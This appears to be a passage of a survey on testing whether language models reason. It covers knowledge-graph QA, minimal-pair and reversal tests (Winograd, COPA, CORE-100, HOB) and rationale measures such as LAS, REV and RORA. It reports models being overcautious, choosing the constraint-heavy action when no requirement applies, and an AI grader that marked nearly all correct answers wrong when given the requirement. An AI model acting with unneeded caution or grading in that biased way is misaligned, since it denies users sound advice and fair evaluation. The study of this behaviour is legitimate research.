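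So counting links works at least as well as the methods designed for reasoning over them. This is evidence about the tests more than about the bigger systems, and Wang and colleagues cautiously conclude that such systems "may only carry out some simple reasoning such as counting". Two other findings make it plausible that MHGRN in particular relies on counting. Its attention formula leaves out the concept in the middle of a path, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell when Raman and colleagues changed the link labels, as it would if the system counted links by type.

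The counter does use the graph, since it added almost six points to RoBERTa's score on CommonsenseQA. Its count measures how closely an option is associated with the question, and the labels let it give more weight to some kinds of association than others. But it cannot follow a cause to its effect through an intermediate step. A path that a person would read as an argument adds to the count in the same way as a path that switches from the metal to the verb.

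### Reasoning outside the graph

A path through ConceptNet can also be an incomplete explanation because it doesn't show what the language model contributes to the answer. In Raman and colleagues' experiment, BERT answered 53.4% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly without a graph.

Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, mainly criticise graph explanations for omitting any reasoning done in the text encoder. This happens because most systems encode the question separately from the graph and combine the two before choosing an answer. Aglionby and Teufel confirmed the problem with an indirect measure of faithfulness and modified MHGRN and QA-GNN to reduce it. *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning* (2023) still described graph explanations as "often not fully representative", for much the same reason.

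### Graphs in the prompt

Researchers were still building systems of this type in November 2024, when *Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced by Graph-Text Alignment for Commonsense Question Answering* appeared. By 2026, however, the usual way to combine a graph with a language model was to write the relevant facts into the model's prompt, which uses no separate graph network and produces no attention path to display.

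In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) ran a corruption test on six such models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Canedo asked them 125 factual questions based on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and scored their answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the right answer. When the models could also use their own knowledge, they scored 0.627 with the right facts, 0.299 with no facts and 0.231 with unrelated facts.

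Canedo then kept the facts that lead to the answer and replaced the surrounding ones until about half of the prompt was irrelevant. The score changed by only 0.003. These models therefore depended on the facts along the path and were largely unaffected by the rest, as a system that follows a path should be. But 46 of the questions needed only one fact, which normally contains the answer, so a model can find and copy the answer without much reasoning.

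False facts also damage these systems far more than they damaged MHGRN on OpenBookQA. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) describes a way to protect a private graph by planting false facts that spoil the answers of anyone who steals it. On questions about films, the planted facts spoiled 94.7% of the answers when a question needed one fact, and 95.8% when it needed three. Sometimes the model did not use a planted fact because it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, for example that a film has only one release date.

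Both experiments use questions whose answers a model can look up in the graph. Nobody appears to have published a full repeat of Raman and colleagues' test with commonsense questions and a current model. Such a test might show little, because a current model has learned most everyday facts in training and could use them instead when the graph is wrong, as Canedo's models often did when given facts about the wrong subject. The test also usually can't be run on an assistant that answers the car wash question, because it has no graph to corrupt.

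## Experiments that change a word: synonym swaps and reversed facts

Researchers can test a chat assistant by editing the question. A model that works out its answers should give the same answer when an edit only replaces a word with a synonym, and a different one when the edit changes a fact that the answer depends on.

In the earlier invented story, Priya has been up all night with a sick child, Tom makes her a coffee, and she gives him a thankful smile. The table shows the answers five rules would produce for this story, for a version with an "appreciative" smile, and for a version in which she fakes the thankful smile.

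| Rule | Original | Synonym swap | Faked smile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infer the feeling from the whole story | grateful | grateful | resentful |
| Always answer "grateful" | grateful | grateful | grateful |
| Pick the option that means the same as a word in the story | grateful | grateful | grateful |
| Answer "grateful" if "thankful" appears, otherwise "bored" | grateful | bored | grateful |
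| Answer "resentful" if "fakes" appears, otherwise "grateful" | grateful | grateful | resentful |

A model that always answers "grateful" passes the synonym swap. A model that uses the synonym rule passes too, because "appreciative" also means much the same as "grateful". A swap can show that a model depends on one particular word, but not that it relies on synonymy.

The faked smile exposes the synonym rule, but passing the reversal half is not enough either. With only two options, a model that changed its answer after every edit would get every reversal right. A rule based only on whether the word "fakes" appears passes both halves without using any information about Tom or the coffee, so testers need many items whose edits have no word in common.

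### Edits that keep the meaning

Some early evidence about wording came from sorting questions without editing them. *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2022) labelled questions about finding an answer in a passage by what each one required. Of the questions that BERT and three similar models got right, more than half needed neither a synonym nor background knowledge, and just under a quarter needed commonsense knowledge. Of those they got wrong, about 30% needed neither, and about half needed commonsense knowledge. Harder questions may differ in other ways too, so this is only a correlation.

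Kwon and colleagues also found that models confuse synonyms with opposites. They had models complete one sentence that called for a synonym of a word and another that called for its opposite. On average, the two sentences shared 41% of their ten most likely completions with the larger BERT model and 33% with GPT-3. Turney's synonym finder had similar trouble with "big" and "small". A model that confuses synonyms with opposites could handle synonym swaps well and still miss a reversed fact.

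In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) rewrote the 285 Winograd sentences in seven ways that don't change the right answer, such as changing the tense. One way was to replace both candidate answers with synonyms or, where the candidates were people, with other names.

| | Original | After the swap | Answers unchanged |
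| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 61.8% | 58.6% | 68.4% |
| RoBERTa | 69.8% | 57.5% | 68.8% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 88.4% | 89.1% | 96.1% |
| People | 97.9% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The drop in accuracy understates how many answers changed. BERT lost three points but changed almost a third of its answers. RoBERTa lost 12 points, or 35 items, but changed its answer on 89, so it must have gone from right to wrong on about 62 items and from wrong to right on about 27. At least some of its original right answers evidently depended on the particular nouns or names in the sentence, which should not affect the answer.

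Fine-tuning on WinoGrande removed the problem, making the model's answers as stable as people's. However, the figures combine synonym swaps with name swaps, and the swaps don't change the word that decides the answer ("big" or "small").

The closest recent study, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests typing errors instead of synonyms. The researchers misspelled 10% of the words in each prompt, either by replacing one letter with that of a neighbouring key or by swapping two letters. In a separate condition, they inserted fillers such as "um" without changing the original words.

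Fillers made almost no difference, but wrong keys lowered scores. On HellaSwag, Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.3% on clean prompts, 87.3% with fillers and 69.3% with wrong keys. On PIQA, wrong keys lowered its score from 89.2% to 72.5%. They lowered GPT-5.4's average score from 90.8% to 81.5% across four tests, which also included yes/no reading questions and school mathematics. With its reasoning mode on, the average fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

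These losses are poor evidence of shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues attribute them to misspelt words being split into unusual tokens, so a model may misread a sentence but still reason well about what it read. Fillers are a fairer test of the first half because they leave every word readable. The models passed that test, but a model that always gives the same answer would pass it too.

### Scoring both twins

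The Winograd designers wrote their items in pairs, but researchers usually scored each sentence separately, which can make a model look better than it is. In one pair, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd and spots her quickly, because "she" always has good luck or because "she" always wears a red turban. Abdou and colleagues found that BERT strongly preferred Alice as the referent both times, although the one wearing the turban is Jade. Of the 15% of items on which BERT favoured the right answer most strongly, between 50% and 60% had a partner among the items on which it favoured the wrong answer most strongly.

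Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, therefore give a point only if a model gets both twins right. In general terms, the score of a group of related items is its lowest individual score:

score(group) = min over the items in the group of score(item)

Random guessing gets both sentences in a pair right 25% of the time. A model that ignores the deciding word gets one twin right and the other wrong in every pair, so it scores 50% on single sentences and 0% on pairs.

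The table gives results for RoBERTa after fine-tuning on WinoGrande.

| Test | Single sentences | Both twins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Winograd items | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Winograd items without the two candidates | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Only the part of the Winograd item with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |

RoBERTa answered both sentences correctly in most of the Winograd pairs, so its answers depended on the deciding word. But it also did better than chance on text that makes no sense, such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Requiring both answers in a pair to be correct does not rule out a shortcut that works on both sentences, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge.

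Elazar and colleagues then tested models without fine-tuning. Since these models are trained to fill in missing words, the researchers replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the deciding word, so the model had to choose "large" or "small" for "the trophy is too ___". BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT all performed at chance when they had to get both sentences in a twin pair right. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the models' apparent common sense came mostly from fine-tuning, and they doubt that any training set is large enough to teach all the facts such questions require.

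Abdou and colleagues' results could also mean that the gap-filling test underestimated RoBERTa's knowledge. RoBERTa improved greatly after fine-tuning on just 2,558 WinoGrande questions, and much larger sets brought quickly diminishing gains. So few questions can hardly contain the facts needed for the Winograd items, and fine-tuning may instead have taught RoBERTa to use knowledge it already had.

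### Swapping cause and effect

A reversal can also change the question while keeping the story and the options the same. Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, did this with COPA, the test of cause and effect. For each of the 500 test items, they wrote a new option that answers the opposite question. If the event is "The accident was my fault", then "I was absent-minded" is a cause and "I felt guilty" is an effect. Each pair of options appears twice, once with each question. A model that ignores the question and picks whichever option is closer in meaning to the event will score 50%.

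| Model | Original COPA | Cause against effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 69.5% | 51.5% |
| RoBERTa | 86.3% | 73.0% |
| ALBERT | 88.0% | 80.5% |
| DeBERTa | 91.6% | 72.3% |

BERT did barely better than a model that ignores the question. DeBERTa, a later model of the same family, scored 72.3%, so it got both halves right in at least 45% of the pairs. That was still 19 points below its score on the original test, where the wrong option is often less closely related to the event.

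In another experiment, Han and Wang added the event itself as a third option. This option matches the event's meaning exactly, but an event cannot cause itself. BERT's accuracy fell to 11.6%, compared with 59.3% when the third option came from an unrelated item, and DeBERTa's fell from 90.8% to 77.9%. The training data never included the event as an option, which may have made the models more likely to choose it. Even so, BERT's result is a clear example of a model choosing a restatement over an explanation.

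Fine-tuning on the balanced version of COPA did not help DeBERTa distinguish cause from effect. Its score on that test fell slightly, to 69.8%. The experimenters then reversed cause and effect in training examples, which made both options wrong, and penalized the model whenever it preferred one. With this penalty, DeBERTa scored 86.3%, and its score on the original test rose slightly. Balancing the word cues had therefore left another shortcut in place, which a researcher who checked only for word cues would have missed.

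### Answers that contradict what a model has learned

*ACCORD* (2024), by Roewer-Després and colleagues, adds made-up facts to CommonsenseQA questions so that a different option follows from them, whereas all the earlier reversals keep real-world facts unchanged. For example, the answer to the river question is "waterfall", because that is where you can catch water in an upright cup. If the context stated that waterfalls were dry and that water poured from the undersides of bridges, the answer would be "bridge". A model that answers from memory, or from the association between "water" and "waterfall", will still choose "waterfall". One weakness is that a model may follow the argument but reject such a strange premise, and so fail for a reason unrelated to shortcuts.

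*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell possible real-world events from impossible ones when word association favors the impossible one. It compares pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" and the same sentence ending in "medication". A guest could discover a cure, though it would be unusual. A medication can't discover anything, but the word is closely related to cures and diseases. A model is right if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability.

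They tested English and Mandarin sentences on dozens of base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. The table gives two models' scores on 154 English pairs of each type.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 100% | 100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 98.1% | 93.5% |
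| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 79.4% | 74.8% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 31.0% | 16.8% |

Both models score very well when the possible ending is also the typical one, but far below the 50% expected from guessing when association favours the impossible ending and nothing favours the possible one. The best English score by any model on the second comparison was 43%. Michaelov and colleagues also followed ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters through training, and none rose above chance on this comparison, whatever their size.

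The probability of a sentence differs somewhat from the probability of the event it describes. People rarely write about guests who discover cures, so a model that gives such a sentence a low probability may be predicting text well. Word frequency also affected the results. Nobody asked these models whether a medication can discover a cure, which a chat assistant would probably answer correctly. The result matters most for tests that choose the option with the highest probability, as many of the older studies did. A right answer on such a test may come largely from association, since the right option is usually also the related one.

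### Selectivity

Li and colleagues reverse facts in requests for practical advice like the car wash question. Each scenario offers two actions. A prominent cue favours one, such as walking because the place is close, but an unstated requirement makes the other one right. They call this other action, which is driving in the car wash question, the constraint-heavy action. They then change one fact so that the requirement no longer applies. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the car isn't needed and walking is better.

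They ask each question several times and measure two probabilities:

p_A = P(constraint-heavy action, with the requirement present)

p_R = P(constraint-heavy action, with the requirement removed)

Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = p_A − p_R

A model is right with probability p_A when the requirement is present and 1 − p_R when it is not. The average of the two is the paired accuracy:

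paired accuracy = ½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) ÷ 2

A model that always says "drive" has a p_A of 1, so it gets a perfect score on any test that contains only questions of the original kind. But its p_R is also 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its paired accuracy is 0.5, the same as for a model that always says "walk" or chooses at random.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a less extreme case. It chose the constraint-heavy action every time the requirement applied (p_A = 1.00) and 18% of the time when it didn't (p_R = 0.18). That gives a selectivity of 0.82 and a paired accuracy of 0.91. It ranked first of ten models by plain accuracy and fourth by paired accuracy.

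The gap between the two kinds of accuracy has a simple form:

p_A − paired accuracy = ½ × [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

The first term in the brackets is how often a model applies a requirement that isn't there, and the second is how often it misses one that is. Plain accuracy therefore overstates the performance of any model that is too cautious more often than it is careless, as all ten models are.

This score is more lenient than the one for Winograd twins. A model that always answers "drive" gets 0.5 here but would get 0 if it had to answer both versions correctly. Going by its most frequent answer to each version, Claude Opus 4.6 got both right in 81 of 100 scenarios and chose the cautious action for both versions in the other 19.

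### CORE-100

Those figures come from CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ by a small edit. In one scenario, the user has to take something across town on foot or by vehicle, and the edit replaces "couch" with "lamp". The median edit changes two tokens, and the two versions of a scenario never differ in length by more than two words.

Claude drafted the texts, and people decided which ones to keep. Five raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario was kept only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the action and two auditors confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. Good items are hard to write. In one rejected scenario, the supposedly right answer assumed that a jewellery shop would not replace a watch battery, but many do.

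Li and colleagues fixed their analysis plan before they queried any model, and then gave each version to each model seven times.

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Paired accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
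| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Even Llama 4 Scout scores well above zero, so every model responds to the requirement to some extent. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores slightly higher than humans, but its 95% confidence interval is 0.82 to 0.92, so the two are practically equal.

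The human score is also too high, because it comes from the same ratings used to select the items. If at least four of five raters prefer the constraint-heavy action in one version and at least four of five prefer the alternative in the other, selectivity can't be lower than 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A new group of raters would probably disagree more. GPT-5.4's 0.610 is therefore close to the lowest human score the selection rule allowed.

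One kind of error is worse than the other. Someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed, while someone who drives there for a gift card only wastes a little fuel. Li and colleagues left out scenarios in which raters found both actions acceptable, but a model may still lose points for a cautious preference that some people share. A high p_R is good evidence that some of the model's right answers don't depend on the requirement, but weaker evidence that its advice is harmful.

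The models mostly missed requirements of the car wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. Across the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for those scenarios and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other types. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.47. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on scenarios of this type when the requirement applied.

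CORE-100 also covers the half of the double test in which the answer should stay the same. In one extra version, Li and colleagues add an irrelevant clause, such as that the couch has a light gray cover, which changed p_A by at most 0.023. In another, they state the requirement explicitly, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry, and Llama 4 Scout's p_A rose from 0.80 to 0.97. So Llama could usually use the requirement when the text stated it, and many of its errors came from failing to infer it.

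The models had to choose between two labelled options. This makes scoring reliable, but their advice may differ in conversation, where a reply can include a question or cover both possibilities. The results are for the versions available in July 2026, and later versions may behave differently.

### The distance sweeps

A model can be right about the car wash without the requirement settling its choice. To find out how this happens, Li and colleagues took seven open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can read, and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance they computed a score:

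s = log P("walk") − log P("drive")

The score is positive if the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense nearby and driving makes sense further away. If the requirement determined the choice, the car wash score would be negative and constant at every distance, while the coffee shop score would still fall as distance increased.

In all seven models, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97, but lay lower, as if the requirement subtracted a roughly constant amount from the preference for walking. No model produced a flat curve. The table shows four of the models, with the shift averaged over all distances.

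| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Shift for the car wash | Car wash score at 10 m | Prefers driving to the car wash from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | −10.1 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | −2.9 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | −2.0 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.5 | −2.1 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B is the only one of the seven models that recommends driving at every distance, yet the requirement shifted its answer far less than it shifted that of Qwen3-4B, which got the question wrong. Qwen3-4B starts with such a strong bias toward walking short distances that even a shift of 10 does not cancel it. GPT-OSS-120B has only a slight bias toward walking, even for a coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift is enough to change its answer to driving.

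A model that applied the requirement perfectly might still produce a sloping curve, because a distance of 10 kilometres is a second good reason to drive to the car wash. But other results support Li and colleagues' reading of GPT-OSS-120B. When the errand is to replace a flat tyre at a tyre shop 10 metres away, the model favours walking. On the CORE-100 scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination, its p_A is only 0.48. Its success with the car wash seems to come from having only a weak bias towards walking, which happens to suit that question.

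The sweeps score the words "walk" and "drive" immediately after the prompt, so the models could not write out reasoning first. The sweeps show how the answer depends on distance and on the requirement, but not how the model computes it.

### Prompts and graders

Adding instructions greatly improved models' answers in studies by Jo and by Wu and colleagues, but only on questions where caution helps, so the models may simply have become more cautious.

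Li and colleagues tested three instructions on CORE-100 with four models: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, which was an increase of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when it broke the goal into steps. When GPT-5.4 listed conditions, its p_A stayed about the same but its p_R rose by 0.05, so the instruction made it apply more requirements that weren't there.

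A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It raised DeepSeek R1's p_R by 0.31 and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. The model's p_A hardly changed, so a test that used only questions with a real requirement would have recorded almost no change.

These results don't prove that Jo's improvement was just caution. Three of the four models started with a p_A above 0.9, which left little room to improve, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at zero on Jo's question. Each instruction also had only one wording. Settling the question for STAR would require running it on the gift card version too.

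An AI grader can introduce the same bias. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to CORE-100 and told it which requirement each scenario was about. For the versions without the requirement, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades matched the models' actual choices in all 480 cases.

### HOB and cues of meaning

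CORE-100 grew out of HOB, a broader benchmark by the same researchers, which has 500 prompts and covers four kinds of misleading cue: closeness, speed, low cost and "semantic match". A semantic match is a place or service that sounds right for the job but can't do it, such as a gas station for someone who needs a tyre repaired. Of the four cues, semantic match is the most similar to the word associations and synonym steps in older tests.

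Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the HOB prompts in which a requirement applies. They did worst when the cue was closeness, averaging 74.0%. Their averages for the other three kinds of cue were between 83.3% and 91.2%, but Li and colleagues don't give a separate figure for semantic match. HOB also pairs semantic match with only one type of requirement, that the service doesn't offer what the user needs, so it would be hard to separate the cue's effect from the requirement's.

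When the researchers removed the requirement, the average fell to 73.9%, which again suggests too much caution. But these versions differ from the originals by 10 words on average, so they are not minimal pairs, and the grader that scored them was given the requirement.

Prompting also looks more helpful on HOB than on CORE-100. Instructing GPT-5.4 to list conditions raised the share of prompts it got right on all ten attempts by 10.6 percentage points where the requirement applied and by 12.1 points where it didn't. If the instruction had only made the model more cautious, its score where the requirement didn't apply would have fallen. The same instruction raised Llama 4 Scout's total score by 6.6 points but lowered its score where the requirement applied by 9.9 points. The two benchmarks differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

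Li and colleagues tried to vary a semantic cue directly. They gave models a nearby place as an option for a tyre repair and described it in seven ways, from a small convenience store to a gas station with a car care center. All six models leaned further towards the place as its description became more related to cars. However, a gas station with a car care center may repair tyres, so the models could have been reasoning correctly, and the researchers draw no conclusion. A better test would use a misleading name that gives no information about the service, such as "The Spare Tyre" for a café.

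Word association could also produce some of the selective answers in CORE-100. "Couch" appears near "van" in ordinary text much more often than "lamp" does, so a model could choose the vehicle for the couch and walking for the lamp without considering weight. It would get both versions right and count as fully selective on that scenario. Further edits could help distinguish word association from reasoning about weight. If the couch is inflatable and still in its box, walking becomes reasonable, and if the lamp is a cast-iron street lamp, it needs a vehicle. A model that considers weight should change its answer in both cases, while one that relies on "couch" and "lamp" alone should not.

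## Measures of whether an explanation says more than the answer

The objection to reaching "joy" through "happy" also applies to written explanations. If a model explains the answer "grateful" by writing that Priya appreciates the help, it has reworded the answer without giving a reason for it. Researchers call a free-text explanation a rationale, and call it vacuous if it only restates the question and answer. Several teams have tried to measure how much a rationale adds to the question and answer.

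### Explanations that give the answer away

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected CoS-E, one of the first sets of explanations for commonsense reasoning. Crowd workers saw a CommonsenseQA question with the right answer marked and explained why it was the most appropriate one. The researchers rejected explanations of fewer than four words and stock phrases such as "X is the only option that is correct". Even so, 58% of the explanations contain the right answer. For example, one question asks what people do during their time off work. The right answer is "take trips", and the explanation is that people usually do something relaxing, such as taking trips.

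The simplest way to score an explanation is to hide the question and see whether a reader can still pick the answer. On questions with three options, BERT scored 84.5% with the explanation instead of the question, and 63.8% with the question but no explanation. People who saw only the explanation chose the right answer 52% of the time. BERT had been trained on thousands of these explanations, so it may have learned the writers' habits, which the people had no chance to do.

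A high score on such a measure is weak evidence of quality, because "the answer is 'take trips'" would get a perfect score. Removing explanations that share a word with an option only partly solves this problem. Rajani and colleagues did this, leaving 23% of the explanations, and BERT scored 67.6% when given these and the question. The remaining explanations evidently helped a little without repeating an option, but some may have used synonyms.

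In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) sought to collect better explanations, and their dataset, ECQA, covers 10,962 CommonsenseQA questions. Each explanation had to include all the facts needed for the right answer, rule out every wrong option and omit anything already stated in the question. For the question of where a frisbee in play is likely to be, the CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA explanation adds that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time, but on a roof or in a tree only after play. ECQA explanations average 50 words, compared with 7 for CoS-E.

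Three judges preferred the ECQA explanation overall in 92% of comparisons. Three other judges rated the facts supporting the right answers, and each judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.77 with the mean of all three. This figure overstates their agreement, because each judge's own score is part of the mean. Three judges who scored independently at random would still have an average correlation of about 0.58 (1 ÷ √3).

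### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, start from the idea that a good explanation helps an observer predict what a model will answer. Their observer, called the simulator, is a small language model, T5-Base. It tries to predict the model's answer, right or wrong, three times: from the question alone, from the rationale alone, and from both. Each rationale gets an item score:

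item score = [correct with question and rationale] − [correct with question alone]

Each bracket is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not, so the item score is 1, 0 or −1. A rationale leaks if the simulator can predict the answer from the rationale alone. The final score, LAS, gives leaking and non-leaking rationales equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (mean item score of leaking rationales + mean item score of non-leaking rationales)

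Suppose a model writes 100 rationales, and 80 of them leak. Those 80 produce a net gain of 24 correct predictions, or 0.30 per rationale, while the other 20 produce a net loss of 3, or −0.15 per rationale. The average over all 100 is 0.21, but LAS is 0.075.

The adjustment made a large difference on CommonsenseQA. One model answered each question before writing an explanation. The simulator predicted 92.3% of the model's answers when given its explanations, and 90.1% of human answers when given human explanations. But the model's LAS was −1.3 percentage points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations. The best model, which wrote a separate explanation for every option before choosing one, scored 10.3.

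LAS limits the influence of leaking rationales as a group, but it doesn't penalise any single rationale for leaking. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the choices are passing out, death and exhaustion. The rationale was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", and the model's answer was evidently "exhaustion". This rationale leaks but still gets the top item score of 1. Hase and colleagues accept this because they don't regard leaking as a fault in itself. About 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak by their measure, and a good reason often makes the answer obvious.

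Three of the researchers checked the simulator by doing its task themselves on 600 items from CommonsenseQA and a test of natural language inference. The rank correlation between their results and the simulator's was 0.53 for judgements of leakage and 0.29 for item scores. Of 159 rationales that the simulator scored 1, the researchers scored 104 as 0, often because they could already predict the answer from the question.

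Crowd workers also rated the quality of explanations on a five-point scale, and their ratings were not clearly related to LAS. The best predictor of a rating was whether the simulator could recover the answer from the explanation alone. On CommonsenseQA, explanations that revealed the answer averaged 2.58 and the others 2.44. This difference is small, but it makes ordinary quality ratings a doubtful standard for judging a measure designed to discount restatement.

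### REV

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale with a vacuous one. A program first turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model then predicts the answer from this statement alone, and another predicts it from the statement and the rationale:

REV = log P(answer | vacuous rationale, rationale) − log P(answer | vacuous rationale)

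A positive score means the rationale makes the answer more probable than the restatement does, and a score of zero means it adds nothing. Both models are T5 Large fine-tuned on human-written rationales.

A rationale can help even when the vacuous statement already contains the answer, because the models receive neither the original question nor the options. They have to infer which words of the statement were the answer. In the mushroom sentence, the answer could be "refrigerator" or "mushrooms".

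A rationale can therefore raise the score just by repeating the answer. For a question about what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, the right answer is "get tired", and a model's rationale was that it's likely to happen "if you are getting tired". This gives no reason, yet it scored 1.36, well above the average of 0.79 for human explanations in ECQA. If the score uses natural logarithms, 1.36 implies that the scoring model gave "get tired" a probability of at most 26% when given only the vacuous statement, because no probability exceeds 1. The repeated phrase probably helped it find the answer in the sentence.

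REV detects many empty rationales. Chen and colleagues tested 250 knowledge-base sentences that contained the right answer but usually had little to do with the question. These averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human explanations of the same questions. There were exceptions, such as "Driveways are located in cars", which scored 0.43 for a question about where to put a car near your house, almost as high as the human explanation's 0.48.

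| Source of the rationale | ECQA | CoS-E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who knew the right answer | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Model given the right answer | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Model that answered first | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Model that explained first | 0.56 | 0.12 |

Crowd workers judged whether each of the four kinds of rationale justified the answer to 230 ECQA questions and, if so, how much it added beyond the question and answer. Their average ratings put the four kinds in the same order as REV did, while LAS reversed the last two. This is some evidence for REV, but matching the order of four averages doesn't show that it can rate a single rationale. On 250 rationales by GPT-3, REV matched human judgments of whether a rationale supported the answer 80% of the time, but that is easier to judge than how much a rationale added.

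### RORA

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to discount the words that leak the answer and measure what the rest of the rationale contributes. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a very small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and find the words that most influence its predictions. The assumption is that such a model is too simple to reason, so the words it relies on are leaks.
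2. Have a second model rewrite those words, once for each possible answer. One version of a rationale might then point to "grateful" and another to "resentful", while the rest of the text stays much the same.
3. Train an evaluator to predict the right answer from the question and every version of the rationale. A penalty applies if rescaling the evaluator's output would improve its predictions on any one set of versions, which discourages it from using words that differ between them.
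4. Train another model to predict the answer from the question alone, and compare the two on the original rationales.

The score for one rationale is

RORA = log P(answer | question, rationale) − log P(answer | question)

where the first probability comes from the evaluator that has learned to ignore leaks. The strength of the penalty matters. On another dataset, a weak penalty left some leaks in the score, while a very strong one pushed the scores of all rationales towards zero.

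Jiang and colleagues also object to REV's baseline. Because a person judging an explanation has read the question, they consider an adjusted REV in which the evaluator receives the question too. The baseline model still receives only the vacuous statement, so the rationale gets credit for information that comes from the question. They report that merely restating the question scores 0.436 under this adjusted REV, while human ECQA explanations scored 0.284 under ordinary REV in the same paper. The objection is sound, but it applies most directly to the adjusted version, which Chen and colleagues did not propose. RORA avoids the problem by including the question on both sides of the comparison.

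### One question, three rationales

This example shows how the measures treat a restatement, a synonym and a real reason. It reuses the story of Priya and Tom's coffee, but without the smile. The model correctly answers "grateful". The numbers are invented.

Suppose the LAS simulator wrongly predicts "bored" from the story alone but predicts "grateful" when any of the three rationales is added. Suppose also that the baseline probability of "grateful" is 0.50 for REV and 0.40 for RORA.

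| Rationale | Leaks? | LAS item score | REV | RORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priya feels grateful towards Tom. | Yes | 1 − 0 = 1 | log(0.50 ÷ 0.50) = 0 | log(0.40 ÷ 0.40) = 0 |
| Priya appreciates what Tom did. | Yes | 1 − 0 = 1 | log(0.60 ÷ 0.50) = 0.18 | log(0.42 ÷ 0.40) = 0.05 |
| Tom saw that Priya was exhausted and wanted to help. | No | 1 − 0 = 1 | log(0.80 ÷ 0.50) = 0.47 | log(0.70 ÷ 0.40) = 0.56 |

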